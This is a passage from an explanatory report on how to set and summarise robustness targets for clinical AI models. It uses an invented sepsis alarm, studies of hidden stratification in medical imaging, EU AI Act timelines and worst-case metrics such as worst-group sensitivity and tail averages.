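Fazilati and colleagues offer the 5% only as an illustration and give no reason for it. The figure is also ambiguous. If the number of false alerts stays the same, the alarm can lose 9 of its 160 true alerts if the figure means 5% of the original F1, or 25 if it means five percentage points.

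A bigger problem is that fewer false alerts can make up for missed patients in F1. Suppose a perturbation lowers every patient's score a little, so that 40 septic patients lose their alert and 175 false alerts disappear. The alarm now misses twice as many septic patients, but the test records no drop because F1 is still 0.372 (240/645). This could easily happen in practice, because anything that lowers all the scores removes both true and false alerts.

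### Comparison with an existing model or with clinicians

A hospital that already has an alarm can set the target for a new one by requiring it to be no less stable than the existing one. Staff know how the existing alarm behaves, which gives the target some meaning. The comparison also avoids one difficulty with a fixed number, because both models are run on the same battery of tests and a harsh battery will lower both scores.

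The usual method is a non-inferiority test, which checks that the new model is worse than the old one by no more than a margin set in advance. For example, the existing alarm might lose 5% of its true alerts when staff round temperatures to the nearest degree. With a margin of two percentage points, the replacement could lose up to 7%. To pass, the new model would have to stay within the margin even at the end of the confidence interval least favourable to it.

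The *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* from the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an American group of health systems and technology companies, includes a comparison of this kind in its guidance for sepsis models. It recommends a non-inferiority assessment against expert clinicians, particularly for tools that prioritize patients. It doesn't specify a margin, so whoever sets one must still choose between a round number and a calculation of harm. A comparison therefore only partly replaces those two sources.

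Comparison also carries over the faults of whatever the hospital uses now. If the existing alarm loses 20% of its true alerts when temperatures are rounded, the same margin allows the new one to lose 22%. The verdict depends on which model the hospital is replacing. Of the three models that Bellibatlu and colleagues ran on the same battery, logistic regression would be a clear improvement over XGBoost but worse than the random forest.

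Clinicians are an even less steady standard. If the target were based on the medical students in the MedPerturb study, a model would be allowed to change its advice as much as the students did when they read summaries. Clinicians are a more useful comparison when the tester has reference labels and can count how many dangerous cases the clinicians and the model each miss on the same altered inputs.

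### Working back from tolerable harm

A flip-rate limit is a poor guide to harm, as the invented sepsis alarm shows. The alarm detects 160 septic patients among 10,000 patients, and a 5% limit allows almost 500 flips. If a perturbation removed the alert for all 160 and changed nothing else, the flip rate would be 1.6%. The alarm would then detect nobody with sepsis but would still pass comfortably, even under RISED's interval rule.

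A model can also fail the test because of a change that does almost no damage. If a perturbation removed all 500 false alerts and one true alert, the flip rate would be just over 5%, and the alarm would fail the test.

To derive a limit from harm, the hospital first decides how many extra missed cases it would tolerate. Suppose it accepts 2 per 10,000 patients. The alarm detects 160 cases among those patients, so the limit is

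2 ÷ 160 = 1.25% of detected cases.

Sensitivity could then fall from 80% to 79%, because the alarm would detect 158 of the 200 septic patients. In general,

permitted loss of detected cases = tolerated extra missed cases per patient ÷ (prevalence × sensitivity).

At a hospital where 10% of patients have sepsis, the alarm would detect 800 cases per 10,000 patients, and the same tolerance would allow a loss of only 0.25%.

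The calculation so far assumes that every patient's record contains the error. This is true in a test, where the tester alters every record, but in practice an error might affect one patient in ten. The alarm could then lose 20 of its 160 detected cases (12.5%) in the test and still lose only about 2 on the ward. This holds only if the error is as common in septic patients as in others, and it might be more common, since staff hurry in an emergency. Losses from different errors also count toward the same allowance, so a hospital that expects both wrong units and missing lab values has to add up the losses from each.

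False alerts need a separate limit, based on how many more the nurses could handle. If they could handle 50 more per 10,000 patients, the alarm may newly alert on up to 50 of the 9,300 healthy patients who previously had no alert, or about 0.5%. A harm-based target therefore has at least two numbers.

### Risk management under ISO 14971

The tolerance of 2 missed cases still needs a justification, and medical device makers already have a procedure for this. ISO 14971, the international standard for managing medical device risks, defines risk as the combination of a harm's likelihood and severity. Under the standard, the manufacturer identifies what could go wrong, estimates the risk, compares it with criteria for acceptable risk, reduces it where necessary, and keeps checking once the device is in use.

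For the sepsis alarm, the chain might start with a temperature entered in the wrong unit. A septic patient then gets no alert, is treated late, and is harmed by the delay. Suppose staff still notice half of these patients in time, and the delay raises the other half's chance of death by 10 percentage points. Each lost alert then causes 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05 deaths on average, so two lost alerts per 10,000 patients would cause 0.1 deaths, or one death per 100,000 patients.

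All of these figures are invented, and real ones would be uncertain. Studies of treatment delays might give a rough estimate of the extra deaths, but few hospitals know how often staff would notice a septic patient without the alarm. Two parts of CHAI's framework could help. One is a failure modes and effects analysis, in which a team records how each step of a process could fail and what would follow. The other is an estimate of how likely each step is to fail.

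ISO 14971 doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable, so the manufacturer still has to choose. A risk of one extra death per 100,000 patients is much easier to debate sensibly than a flip rate of 5%, because doctors and patients can compare the deaths with the number of lives the alarm is likely to save. They can also dispute each estimate separately.

A harm-based limit is also harder to test because it applies to the 160 detected cases instead of all 10,000 patients. Even if none of the 160 cases loses its alert, they are too few to show that the loss is below 1.25%.

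### What European law requires

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act sets robustness requirements for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. They must also be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies, including those that arise when people use them. That would cover a nurse's typing error or a weight in the wrong unit. A separate paragraph deals with deliberate attacks.

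Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets no numerical target for robustness, but it requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and ways of measuring it. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, a legal and technical analysis from 2025, examines the difficulties of putting the article into practice and aims to help the people developing those methods.

Other parts of the Act come closer to requiring a target. Article 9, on risk management, requires developers to test high-risk systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they defined beforehand and that suit the system's purpose. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to state the level of robustness that the developer tested. A developer must therefore set a pass mark before seeing the results, but the Act doesn't specify its value. The phrase "as resilient as possible" suggests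 that meeting the pass mark may not be enough if a simple check on units would prevent further errors.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start for many high-risk systems in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. There are now two dates:

| Type of high-risk system | Duties apply from |
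| --- | --- |
| Systems for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems that are, or are safety components of, products covered by the laws in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

Medical devices fall under the later date because the regulation lists the EU's laws on medical devices and in vitro diagnostics (tests on samples such as blood) in Annex I. Taylor Wessing, a law firm, concludes that AI-enabled devices and diagnostics remain within the high-risk rules, and Freshfields, another law firm, gives August 2028 as the deadline for AI in medical devices. A device counts as high-risk only if device law requires an outside body to assess it, as it does for most diagnostic software.

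The rules for emergency triage software are less clear, because Annex III lists triage of emergency patients as a high-risk use and the software may also be a medical device. The new regulation clarifies that developers of systems in both groups should follow the assessment procedure under device law. It does not necessarily settle which date applies, so a cautious developer would prepare for December 2027.

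Besides the postponement, two other rules may limit Article 15's effect on medical AI at first. A model already on sale when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly, although models intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The Commission can also limit some duties, including those in Article 15, where device law already gives equal or better protection. It has until August 2027 to specify which duties.

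Meanwhile, manufacturers must follow existing device law, which requires software to be repeatable and reliable and to perform as intended. That law doesn't set a numerical target for robustness either.

### Guidance and standards elsewhere

In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance for AI-enabled medical devices, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. In it, the FDA asks manufacturers to describe how they validated a model and to report its performance, including in relevant groups of patients, with a measure of uncertainty. The draft doesn't set a general pass mark for robustness. It was still a draft at the start of 2026, and even a final version would contain only nonbinding recommendations.

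The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks. Its first part, from 2021, is an overview of methods. The second, from 2023, explains how to use formal methods, which can prove mathematically that a network's output stays within stated limits for every input in a defined range. Such a proof is stronger evidence than a test on sample inputs, but the tester has to supply both the range and the limits. The series doesn't cover models such as XGBoost, which aren't neural networks.

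FUTURE-AI, an international consensus guideline published in 2025, makes robustness one of its six principles for trustworthy medical AI. It recommends that developers identify how data are likely to vary in practice, train on representative data, and evaluate the model against that variation. Like the AI risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, it lets the user set the pass mark.

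None of these documents sets a numerical target. Bellibatlu and colleagues reach the same conclusion about FUTURE-AI, the American framework and the EU's AI Act, and present RISED as a way to fill the gap. That gives them an interest in finding a gap, but the text of Article 15 of the AI Act supports their conclusion. A developer who claims that a flip rate below 5% meets a regulatory requirement is therefore wrong, at least for now.

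### Whether everybody should use the same target

A common target would let hospitals compare products without working out what each company meant by "robust". It would also stop developers from choosing the target after seeing the result. RISED lets users change its limits, so a developer whose model scored 0.064 could decide that 0.075 was more appropriate for their setting and report a pass. A small clinic with no statistician may also be better off with a rough common limit than with none.

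Bellibatlu and colleagues argue for clear verdicts partly because companies have fixed biased products after researchers published figures about those products. A plain "fail" is harder to ignore than a score that nobody knows how to interpret. But they acknowledge that a verdict keeps a model out of use only if the hospital treats it as binding.

A flip rate depends on the battery, the decision threshold and how common the condition is, so two models that both score below 5% may have passed very different tests. A common limit would also reward developers for choosing mild perturbations. And the harm from a flip varies widely, from losing a sepsis alert, which can be fatal, to losing a reminder about a routine cholesterol test, which usually isn't.

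Even without a common target score, a developer can get much of the benefit of one by writing down its own target, test battery and decision rule before the test, and publishing them with a date. This prevents the developer from changing the target afterwards. The developer can still set a low target at the start, but a hospital can see it and ask for the reasons behind it.

Common test conditions are more useful than a common pass mark for comparing products. For accuracy, CHAI's framework recommends reporting a sepsis model's positive predictive value at the threshold where sensitivity is 90%, but does not state what value is good enough. A robustness test could likewise specify the perturbations and the sensitivity at which to apply them, and require developers to report how many detected cases no longer trigger an alert. Each hospital could then compare that figure with a limit based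 on its own patients and staff.

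## Why an average can hide failures on rare and dangerous cases

A clinical model can meet its robustness target and still fail many of the patients who need it most. The argument for this has four premises, which need different kinds of support.

| Premise | What supports it |
| --- | --- |
| An average weights each group of patients by its share of the test set | Arithmetic |
| Dangerous cases are a small share of the test set | A count of the cases |
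| Failures can cluster in dangerous cases | Arithmetic shows that this is possible, but only test results show that it happens |
| A failure in a dangerous case does more harm than one in an ordinary case | Medical evidence, and a judgement about how to compare harms |

If all four hold, a model can have a good average and still cause an unacceptable amount of harm. A model with a good average may also be safe, but the average is not enough to establish that.

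### A sepsis alarm that passes its test

The invented sepsis alarm detects 160 of the 200 septic patients among 10,000 and raises 500 false alerts. Suppose a hospital tests it by rounding every temperature to the nearest degree. The alarm then misses 40 of the 160 septic patients it had detected. Among the 9,800 patients without sepsis, 30 get a new false alert and 30 who had one no longer get one.

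| | Original | Rounded temperatures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Septic patients detected | 160 | 120 |
| Septic patients missed | 40 | 80 |
| False alerts | 500 | 500 |
| Accuracy | 94.6% | 94.2% |
| Specificity | 94.9% | 94.9% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 60% |

The decision changed for 100 of the 10,000 patients, so the flip rate is 1%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.8% to 1.2%. The alarm would easily pass a test with a 5% limit. If this were one of four perturbations and the other three flipped nobody, the average flip rate would be only 0.25%. Yet the alarm now misses twice as many septic patients. That is 40 extra missed cases per 10,000 patients, when the hospital in the earlier harm calculation would tolerate only 2.

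Splitting the flip rate by group shows why it stays so low. The decision changed for 20% of the septic patients and about 0.6% of the others:

flip rate = (2% × 20%) + (98% × 0.6%) = 0.4% + 0.6% = 1%.

Septic patients are 2% of the test set, so even a very large change among them adds only 0.4 points.

Sensitivity shows the damage because it is an average over septic patients only, but it can still hide failures in a smaller group of them. Suppose 20 of the 200 septic patients have no fever, which is common in older people with serious infections. One of them might have a temperature of 37.4 °C, a slight rise that the alarm used but that rounding turns into a normal 37 °C. Rounding reduces detections in this group from 16 to 2.

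| | Detected originally | Detected after rounding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 septic patients without fever | 16 (80%) | 2 (10%) |
| 180 septic patients with fever | 144 (80%) | 118 (66%) |

Before the perturbation, sensitivity was 80% in both groups, so an ordinary test comparing them would have shown no difference. Afterward, overall sensitivity was 60%, and someone who saw only that figure would not know that the alarm had almost stopped working for patients without fever.

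### How much an average can hide

The worst failure rate that an average allows in any one group is

highest possible failure rate in the group = average failure rate ÷ the group's share of the test set,

up to a maximum of 100%. With an average of exactly 5%, the formula gives these limits:

| Group's share of the test set | Highest possible failure rate in the group |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 10% |
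| 20% | 25% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 5% or less | 100% |

A 5% limit therefore does not protect a group that makes up less than 5% of the test set. The hospital could lower the limit, but septic patients without fever are only 0.2% of the test set, or 20 patients in 10,000. To guarantee that no more than 2 of these 20 got a different decision, the hospital would have to limit the flip rate to 0.02%, or 2 patients in 10,000. An alarm that relies on noisy measurements could almost never meet that limit, and most of the models that failed would be harmless.

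Every average has this defect, not just robustness scores. Accuracy fell by only 0.4 points in the example. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* says that, for performance measures in general, larger subsets can dominate a figure calculated on the whole test set and hide a model's poor performance on a smaller one.

An average is an unreliable pass mark because it can hide serious failures. How much it hides depends on how different the cases in it are. An average over 500 patients with similar symptoms, for whom a mistake would be about equally serious, hides very little. But a sepsis alarm's flip rate, which measures how often altering the input changes the alarm's output, counts a lost alert for a dying patient the same as a cancelled alert for a healthy one. Sensitivity is also an average, but it is much more useful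 here because it includes only patients who have sepsis.

### Whether dangerous cases are rare in tests

For most conditions, dangerous cases are rare. In the evaluation of Epic's sepsis alarm, between 2.2% and 7.1% of patient encounters involved sepsis, and only some of those patients would have come to harm without an alert. Serious forms of a disease also tend to be less common than mild ones.

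However, the tester controls the mix of cases. The makers of many imaging benchmarks select equal numbers of patients with and without a disease, so the disease is not rare in the test, though its unusual forms may be. In the ICU mortality study, researchers made thousands of synthetic patients with critical readings, so an average over those patients could not hide failures on critical readings as a whole. It could still hide failures on one kind of reading, such as slow breathing, if the model did well on another, such as fast breathing. Anyone relying on an average therefore needs to know how many dangerous cases it includes.

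### Hidden stratification

The best-known evidence that failures cluster comes from medical imaging. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) uses the term "hidden stratification" for when one label covers several kinds of case that nobody has labelled separately. "Lung cancer", for example, includes solid and partly solid tumours, in the centre of the lung and at its edge. Without separate labels, nobody can calculate how well a model does on each kind.

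One example is pneumothorax, air that has leaked into the space around a lung and can make it collapse. A radiologist reviewed the errors of a model trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays and noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat a pneumothorax. The researchers then labelled every pneumothorax in the test set by whether a drain was visible.

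| Pneumothorax cases | AUROC |
| --- | --- |
| All | 0.87 |
| With a chest drain (80% of cases) | 0.94 |
| Without a chest drain (20% of cases) | 0.77 |

The model had probably learned to recognise the drain, which is easier to see than the thin line at the edge of a collapsed lung. Patients with a drain are already being treated and are usually safe, whereas an untreated pneumothorax can kill. So the model did worst on the patients for whom an alert would matter most, and there were four times as many of the easy cases. (If the same X-rays without pneumothorax served as the comparison throughout, the overall AUROC should be the weighted average of the other two, about 0.91. The three published figures probably come from slightly different sets of images.)

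A hip fracture detection model had a less dramatic problem. It had an AUROC of 0.994 and detected 98.1% of 643 fractures, but only 91.1% of the 81 fractures in the part of the thigh bone's neck that the study calls cervical. These percentages imply that it missed about 12 fractures, about 7 of them cervical, although only 13% of all the fractures were cervical. The model also detected only 90% of the 38 fractures that the radiologist classed as subtle. The misses clearly cluster, but the numbers are small, and a model that misses 7 of 81 cervical fractures might still be very useful.

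In a third collection, a model sorted X-rays of arms and legs into normal and abnormal. It did worst on worn joints, which were neither rare nor especially dangerous. They made up 43% of the abnormal cases, and the AUROC for them was 0.76, compared with 0.91 overall. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues consider this gap clinically unimportant because joint wear seldom needs urgent attention. The original labels were also unreliable, with only 60% of the worn joints marked as abnormal.

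Failures clustered in all three collections, but they clustered in the most dangerous cases in only one of them. The researchers suggest that failures cluster when a kind of case is rare, its labels are poor, its signs are subtle, or another feature of the image, such as a drain, reveals the answer. Rare and subtle cases are often dangerous in medicine, so it isn't a coincidence that failures can cluster in dangerous cases, but testers can't assume this happens with every model.

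### Error rates that shift while AUROC stays still

The hidden stratification research used ordinary images, so it shows that mistakes cluster but not whether flips do. In their 2023 chest X-ray stress tests, Islam and colleagues found that altered images shifted the error rates but hardly changed the AUROC. They also broke the results down by diagnosis and patient group, which makes their work more relevant to whether flips cluster.

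The same perturbation affected some diagnoses more than others. It also affected some patient groups differently, including Black patients, who made up 7% of the main dataset. In some of these comparisons, sensitivity and the false positive rate rose or fell together, as they would if the perturbation had shifted that group's scores up or down. An AUROC calculated for that group alone would not show such a shift.

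The shifts also depended on the type of network. Two transformers had steadier error rates than two older convolutional networks. One of the transformers lost much of its advantage when the researchers trained it from scratch instead of starting from a version already trained on everyday photographs. The paper charts the shifts without stating their size, so it is good evidence that groups can react differently, but only weak evidence of how many patients this would affect.

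### More recent evidence on clustering

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues needed a radiologist to notice the missing drains. Later researchers have tried to automatically find groups of images on which a model performs poorly. In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) used a general image model to represent each image as a list of numbers, added the tested model's predictions, and used an algorithm to sort the images into 15 groups.

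In a test on 22,281 chest X-rays, accuracy at detecting an enlarged heart was around 90% for most groups of images but below 60% for some. Grouping the same X-rays by 20 recorded attributes, including age, sex and other illnesses, did not reveal any group that weak. In a test on 68,496 images of skin lesions, accuracy was 5% for one group of 738. That group was about 1% of the test set, so its failure lowered overall accuracy by only about one point.

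The group with 5% accuracy contained 17 malignant lesions and 721 benign ones. The model was wrong about roughly 700 of them, so at least 680 of the mistakes must have been false alarms. The failures were heavily concentrated in this group, but at most 17 of them could have been missed cancers.

The method may also exaggerate the gaps, because the algorithm used the model's own predictions to form the groups. If nearly all lesions in a collection are benign, a group of the lesions that the model calls malignant will have very low accuracy almost by definition. Bissoto and colleagues also tested the method on X-rays to which they had added artificial marks, so they knew which groups the model would fail on, and the method found them. This test is stronger evidence for the method than the 5% is.

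Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, avoid this problem by grouping X-rays without using the model's predictions. They work at AZmed, which sells software for reading X-rays. For each image, they calculated how much of the signal lies in broad shapes and how much in fine detail, a balance that depends on factors such as sharpness, noise and the make of the machine. They then grouped images with similar profiles and compared the model's AUROC between groups.

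The AUROC varied more between these groups than between random groups of the same sizes with the same mix of sick and healthy patients, sometimes nearly twice as much. This held for three diagnoses, three types of network, and every number of groups from 2 to 10. Chance differences in group size or disease rates therefore can't explain the result. Part of the variation could come from combining X-rays from four sources, because the profiles may separate X-rays by source and the model had been trained on only one of them. But performance also varied between groups within a single source.

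Halimi and colleagues also merged all groups of fewer than 10 images into one set of unusual X-rays. The model often did worse on this set, for instance when looking for fluid around the lungs in two of the collections, but it did better in a third. So an unusual image isn't always harder for the model, and it doesn't necessarily show a dangerous condition. The study did not examine how ill the patients were.

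*Beyond Metadata* (2026), summarising the wider research, also reports that failures in medical imaging often cluster in technical, anatomical or demographic groups, which don't always match the information developers have recorded. Together, the studies are strong evidence that clustering is common in imaging models. The evidence that failures cluster among the patients in most danger is thinner and depends heavily on the chest drain example. The ICU mortality study offers similar evidence for models that use patient records, since some of its models had a good AUROC but gave no alert for very slow breathing or very low glucose.

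### How unequal the harms are

A missed case usually does more harm than a false alert, but how much more depends on the condition. In the ADNEX calculation for ovarian tumours, catching a cancer counts as a benefit of 80 and an unnecessary operation as a harm of 5, a ratio of 16 to 1.

The ratio can also be worked out from the threshold that somebody chooses. In a study of hospital readmissions, Salim and Ibrahim (2026), in *A Machine Learning Approach for Predicting 30-Day Hospital Readmission*, use a measure called net benefit, which gives credit for true alerts and subtracts a penalty for false ones. With N patients and a risk threshold p,

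net benefit = true alerts ÷ N − (false alerts ÷ N) × p ÷ (1 − p).

At the 10% threshold Salim and Ibrahim use, a false alert counts one ninth (0.1/0.9) as much as a true alert. They consider thresholds from 1% to 30% plausible for readmission programmes. A missed patient counts as much as 99 false alerts at 1% and 2.3 at 30%, so missing a patient is worse throughout that range, but how much worse is largely a matter of judgement. They chose 10% because it is close to the actual readmission rate and seemed realistic, and did not estimate the harms.

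Suppose the hospital with the sepsis alarm uses the ratio of 16 to 1. Per 10,000 patients, the alarm's net benefit is 160 − 500/16, or about 129 detected cases. After the rounding perturbation, it is 120 − 500/16, or about 89. The perturbation changes 1% of the alarm's decisions but reduces its net benefit by 31%.

### Whether rare failures matter to the total

An economist might object that rare failures add little to total harm, even if each one is severe. If a fault kills one patient in a million, a hospital would probably save more lives by fixing a common fault that does moderate damage. This holds even if the model runs in a thousand hospitals, because its benefits grow at the same rate as its harms.

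The objection is partly right even in the sepsis example. Patients with fever lost more alerts than those without (26 versus 14) because there are nine times as many of them. If every lost alert does the same harm, most of the harm is in the larger group, and the hospital should not spend all its effort on the smaller one.

But a lost alert may do more harm to some patients than to others. The earlier calculation assumed that staff notice half of the septic patients whom the alarm misses, and that the delay raises the other half's risk of death by 10 percentage points. Fever is one of the signs staff look for, so suppose they notice only one in ten of the missed patients who have no fever.

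| | Alerts lost | Share unnoticed by staff | Extra deaths per 10,000 patients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Septic patients with fever | 26 | 50% | 26 × 0.5 × 0.10 = 1.3 |
| Septic patients without fever | 14 | 90% | 14 × 0.9 × 0.10 = 1.26 |

In these invented figures, a group of 20 patients has nearly as many extra deaths as a group of 180. Features that make a patient hard for a model to assess, such as subtle or missing signs, can also make the patient hard for staff to assess. In those cases, neither the model nor the staff reliably protects the patient.

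The objection therefore shows that not every rare failure deserves priority. It doesn't support the flip rate, which leaves out how serious each failure is, because total harm can't be calculated without that information. A total also doesn't show how the harm is shared. Many people would object to an alarm that misses 90% of septic patients in one recognisable group, even if the group is small. It might also be easy to protect those patients, for example by telling staff not to rely on the alarm when a patient has no fever. Other remedies, such as reporting the worst group separately, depend on somebody having found the group first.

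### Stable models that are no use

A model can also get a good robustness score because it rarely raises an alert. This is a separate problem from an average hiding poor results in one group, since the model may miss nearly everyone it was meant to find.

The clearest example is RISED's readmission model for patients with diabetes, trained on the Diabetes 130 dataset. Its average flip rate was 0.0004, meaning that each perturbation changed the decision for about 8 of 19,899 patients on average, but its AUROC was only 0.636. Bellibatlu and colleagues write that the model passes "by three orders of magnitude", but its flip rate is 1/125 of the limit, a difference of about two orders of magnitude.

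The flip rate is probably so low because almost no patients have scores near the 0.5 threshold. Bellibatlu and colleagues do not publish the distribution of scores, so this is an inference.

The main evidence is that moving the threshold changed the decision for up to 49% of patients, which fits about half of them scoring between 0.1 and 0.5. That half is very unlikely to have scored between 0.5 and 0.9 instead. Only about 11% of the hospital stays in this dataset led to readmission within 30 days, and the model's average squared error was 0.096, close to the 0.099 it would get by giving every patient a risk of 11%. A model this weak would almost certainly have a larger error if it gave half of the patients a risk above 50%.

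This shows that most scores are low, but many could still be just under 0.5. RISED's check on borderline patients found that at most 15% of patients were within 0.05 of the threshold, which rules out only the extreme case.

A different XGBoost model trained on the same data provides better support. *Predicting 30-Day Hospital Readmission in Patients With Diabetes Using Machine Learning* (Emi-Johnson and Nkrumah, 2025) reports an accuracy of 89% for this model, the same as a model would get by never predicting a readmission. The model identified 41 of the 2,285 stays that led to readmission, or less than 2%. About 44% of its alerts were correct, so it must have raised only about 94 alerts for 20,354 stays. (Another table in the paper lists 1,172 false positives, which contradicts these figures.) *Early Prediction of Unplanned 30-Day Hospital Readmission*, which studied a different set of patients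 with a readmission rate of 11.7%, found a threshold of 0.5 infeasible and used others.

If RISED's model raises alerts as rarely as the one in the 2025 study, it could hardly fail the test. A perturbation that cancelled every alert would give a flip rate below 0.5%, which is a tenth of the limit. The model could fail only if perturbations produced new alerts for nearly 1,000 patients.

Bellibatlu and colleagues point out that this model passes on stability but fails on other measures. Its AUROC differed by 0.26 between the patient groups where it performed best and worst, and they note that in some groups it ranks patients almost at random. A hospital that looked only at the robustness score would miss these failures.

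*Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models for Central Venous Catheter Assessment* also shows that stability and usefulness do not always go together. It compared how well intensive care doctors and several models judged whether a catheter tip was in the right place on chest X-rays of good and poor quality. The results are in balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, where a model that always gives the same answer scores 0.5.

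| Catheter tip position | Good-quality X-rays | Poor-quality X-rays |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doctors | 0.748 | 0.749 |
| Language models | 0.499 | 0.502 |

Neither group did noticeably worse on the poor images, so they would appear equally robust on a measure based on the drop in performance. But only the doctors were right much more often than chance. This isn't a perturbation test, because the two columns come from different X-rays rather than altered copies of the same ones. It does show that a stable result means little when performance starts no better than chance.

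### Whether a poor score is still a valid warning

Even if a good score offers little reassurance, a poor one might still be a reliable sign of trouble. For yes-or-no decisions, this can be proved. If a perturbation leaves the correct answer unchanged and the model's decision flips, exactly one of its two decisions is wrong. Therefore

error rate on the originals + error rate on the altered versions ≥ flip rate.

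If 20% of decisions flip, the model must be wrong about at least 10% of patients on one of the two versions of the input. We can conclude this without knowing the correct answers or how the harms compare. So although an average can hide failures, any flips it does report show that some occurred.

This defence of the score largely succeeds, provided the perturbations don't change the correct label. But a high flip rate indicates how many errors there are, not how dangerous they are. It is a good reason to check which decisions changed, but not enough to reject the model.

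The warning also becomes less useful once a developer tries to avoid it, because the easiest way to lower a flip rate is often to raise the decision threshold until very few patients score near it. If the developer of the sepsis alarm raised the threshold from 0.5 to 0.95, the alarm would probably flip far less often and pass more easily, but it would detect far fewer patients with sepsis.

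## Worst-case results, severity weights and profiles

Testers can summarise robustness results in ways that hide less than a plain average does. Suppose the hospital in the invented sepsis example tests its alarm with three perturbations besides rounded temperatures. On unaltered records, the alarm detects 16 of the 20 septic patients without fever and 144 of the 180 with fever.

| Perturbation | Alerts lost, no fever (of 16) | Alerts lost, fever (of 144) | New false alerts | Cancelled false alerts | Flip rate |
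| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Temperature rounded to nearest degree | 14 | 26 | 30 | 30 | 1.0% |
| One lab value missing | 1 | 5 | 150 | 44 | 2.0% |
| Blood pressure rounded to nearest 10 | 0 | 4 | 28 | 28 | 0.6% |
| Pulse off by two beats | 0 | 2 | 20 | 18 | 0.4% |

The average flip rate is 1%. Other summaries of the same four rows make the alarm look much worse.

### The worst subgroup

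One option is to report the result for whichever group the model serves worst:

worst-group sensitivity = lowest sensitivity in any listed group.

When temperatures are rounded, which is a common error, the alarm detects 2 of the 20 septic patients without fever, so its worst-group sensitivity is 10%. If the tester averages over the four perturbations before finding the worst group, sensitivity is 61% without fever and 75% with it, and the near-total failure on rounded temperatures looks like a moderate gap between the groups.

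The tester has to list the groups first, and a developer who checks two groups will usually report a better score than one who checks twenty, partly because small groups can do badly by chance. To show the uncertainty, *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021) redraws the test patients 1,000 times and records the worst group's result each time, whichever group that is.

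The group with the worst result can also depend on the measure. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a chest X-ray model had its lowest F1 in patients under 40 in every dataset with age data (0.436, 0.622 and 0.339). The paper attributes this to their small share of the data, but patients under 40 made up 31.8% of one dataset. Another possible reason is that F1, like positive predictive value, falls when a disease is rarer, and many lung and heart problems are rarer in young people. A model with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity has an F1 of 0.80 if 20% of patients have the disease and 0.58 if 5% do.

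Some testers report the gap between the best and worst groups instead. That is riskier, because a developer can close the gap by making the model worse for the best group.

### The mean of the worst few per cent

A tail average doesn't need a list of groups. The tester gives each patient a loss, sorts the patients by loss, and averages over the worst few per cent:

tail average = total loss among the worst-affected patients ÷ number of those patients.

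If a lost alert counts as 16, a new false alert as 1 and everything else as 0, the total loss for the rounded temperatures is 40 × 16 + 30 = 670. The average loss is then 0.067 over all 10,000 patients and 6.7 over the worst 1%.

Investors use the same measure, called conditional value at risk, for the average loss in their worst scenarios. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024) explain in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* that it is useful for testing models because it equals the worst average loss in any subgroup that makes up at least the chosen share of patients. They define subgroups by attributes such as age and race, estimate the expected loss for each combination, and average over the worst combinations. They tested a model that predicts doses of the blood thinner warfarin and found that its errors varied significantly across combinations of age and race. Separate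 breakdowns by age and by race did not show this variation.

The tester still has to choose the share. For warfarin, Li and colleagues suggest 5%, the size of the smallest racial group among patients aged 50 or over. They also do the reverse, setting an acceptable loss and finding the smallest group size that guarantees it. If the hospital accepts an average loss of 1, the sepsis alarm meets that limit for every group of at least 670 patients, or 6.7% of patients. Septic patients without fever are a far smaller group, so the guarantee doesn't cover them.

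If the loss records only whether a decision flipped, a tail average adds nothing to the average flip rate. It equals the highest flip rate possible in a group the size of the tail, which can be calculated from the average. A tail average is informative only when losses differ in size or when the tester estimates an expected loss for each kind of patient.

An average of the worst results doesn't identify who was harmed. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) points out that the standard version of this measure gives the same result whether large losses are spread over many kinds of case or concentrated in one that the model always gets wrong. The measure also needs more data. According to *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026), a paper on AI agents, estimating the average of the worst 1% can take about 100 times as many cases as estimating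 an ordinary average to the same precision.

### The worst perturbation

The tester can also take the worst result over perturbations:

worst-perturbation flip rate = highest flip rate under any perturbation in the battery.

The sepsis alarm's highest flip rate is 2%, from the missing lab value. Rounding temperatures causes fewer flips but is more dangerous, because it loses 40 alerts and the missing lab value loses only 6. Rounding is the worst perturbation by sensitivity, with a sensitivity of 60%.

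A developer can improve the average score by adding mild perturbations, but not the worst-case score. RISED's XGBoost model could have passed on its average that way, but its worst result would still have been 10.1%. However, one unrealistic perturbation can determine the whole worst-case score. In a graded battery like the one Islam and colleagues used, the worst result depends mostly on how much blur the tester applied.

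A percentile is a compromise between the average and the worst result. Zhang, Tran and Weng (2025), in *Intervention Efficiency and Perturbation Validation Framework*, make many noisy copies of a validation set, score each candidate model on every copy, and combine the scores with a rule the user chooses, such as the 25th percentile. Because every copy gets the same kinds of noise at the same strength, the percentile shows how much the score depends on the random draw and would not identify a weakness to one kind of error.

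### Certified robustness

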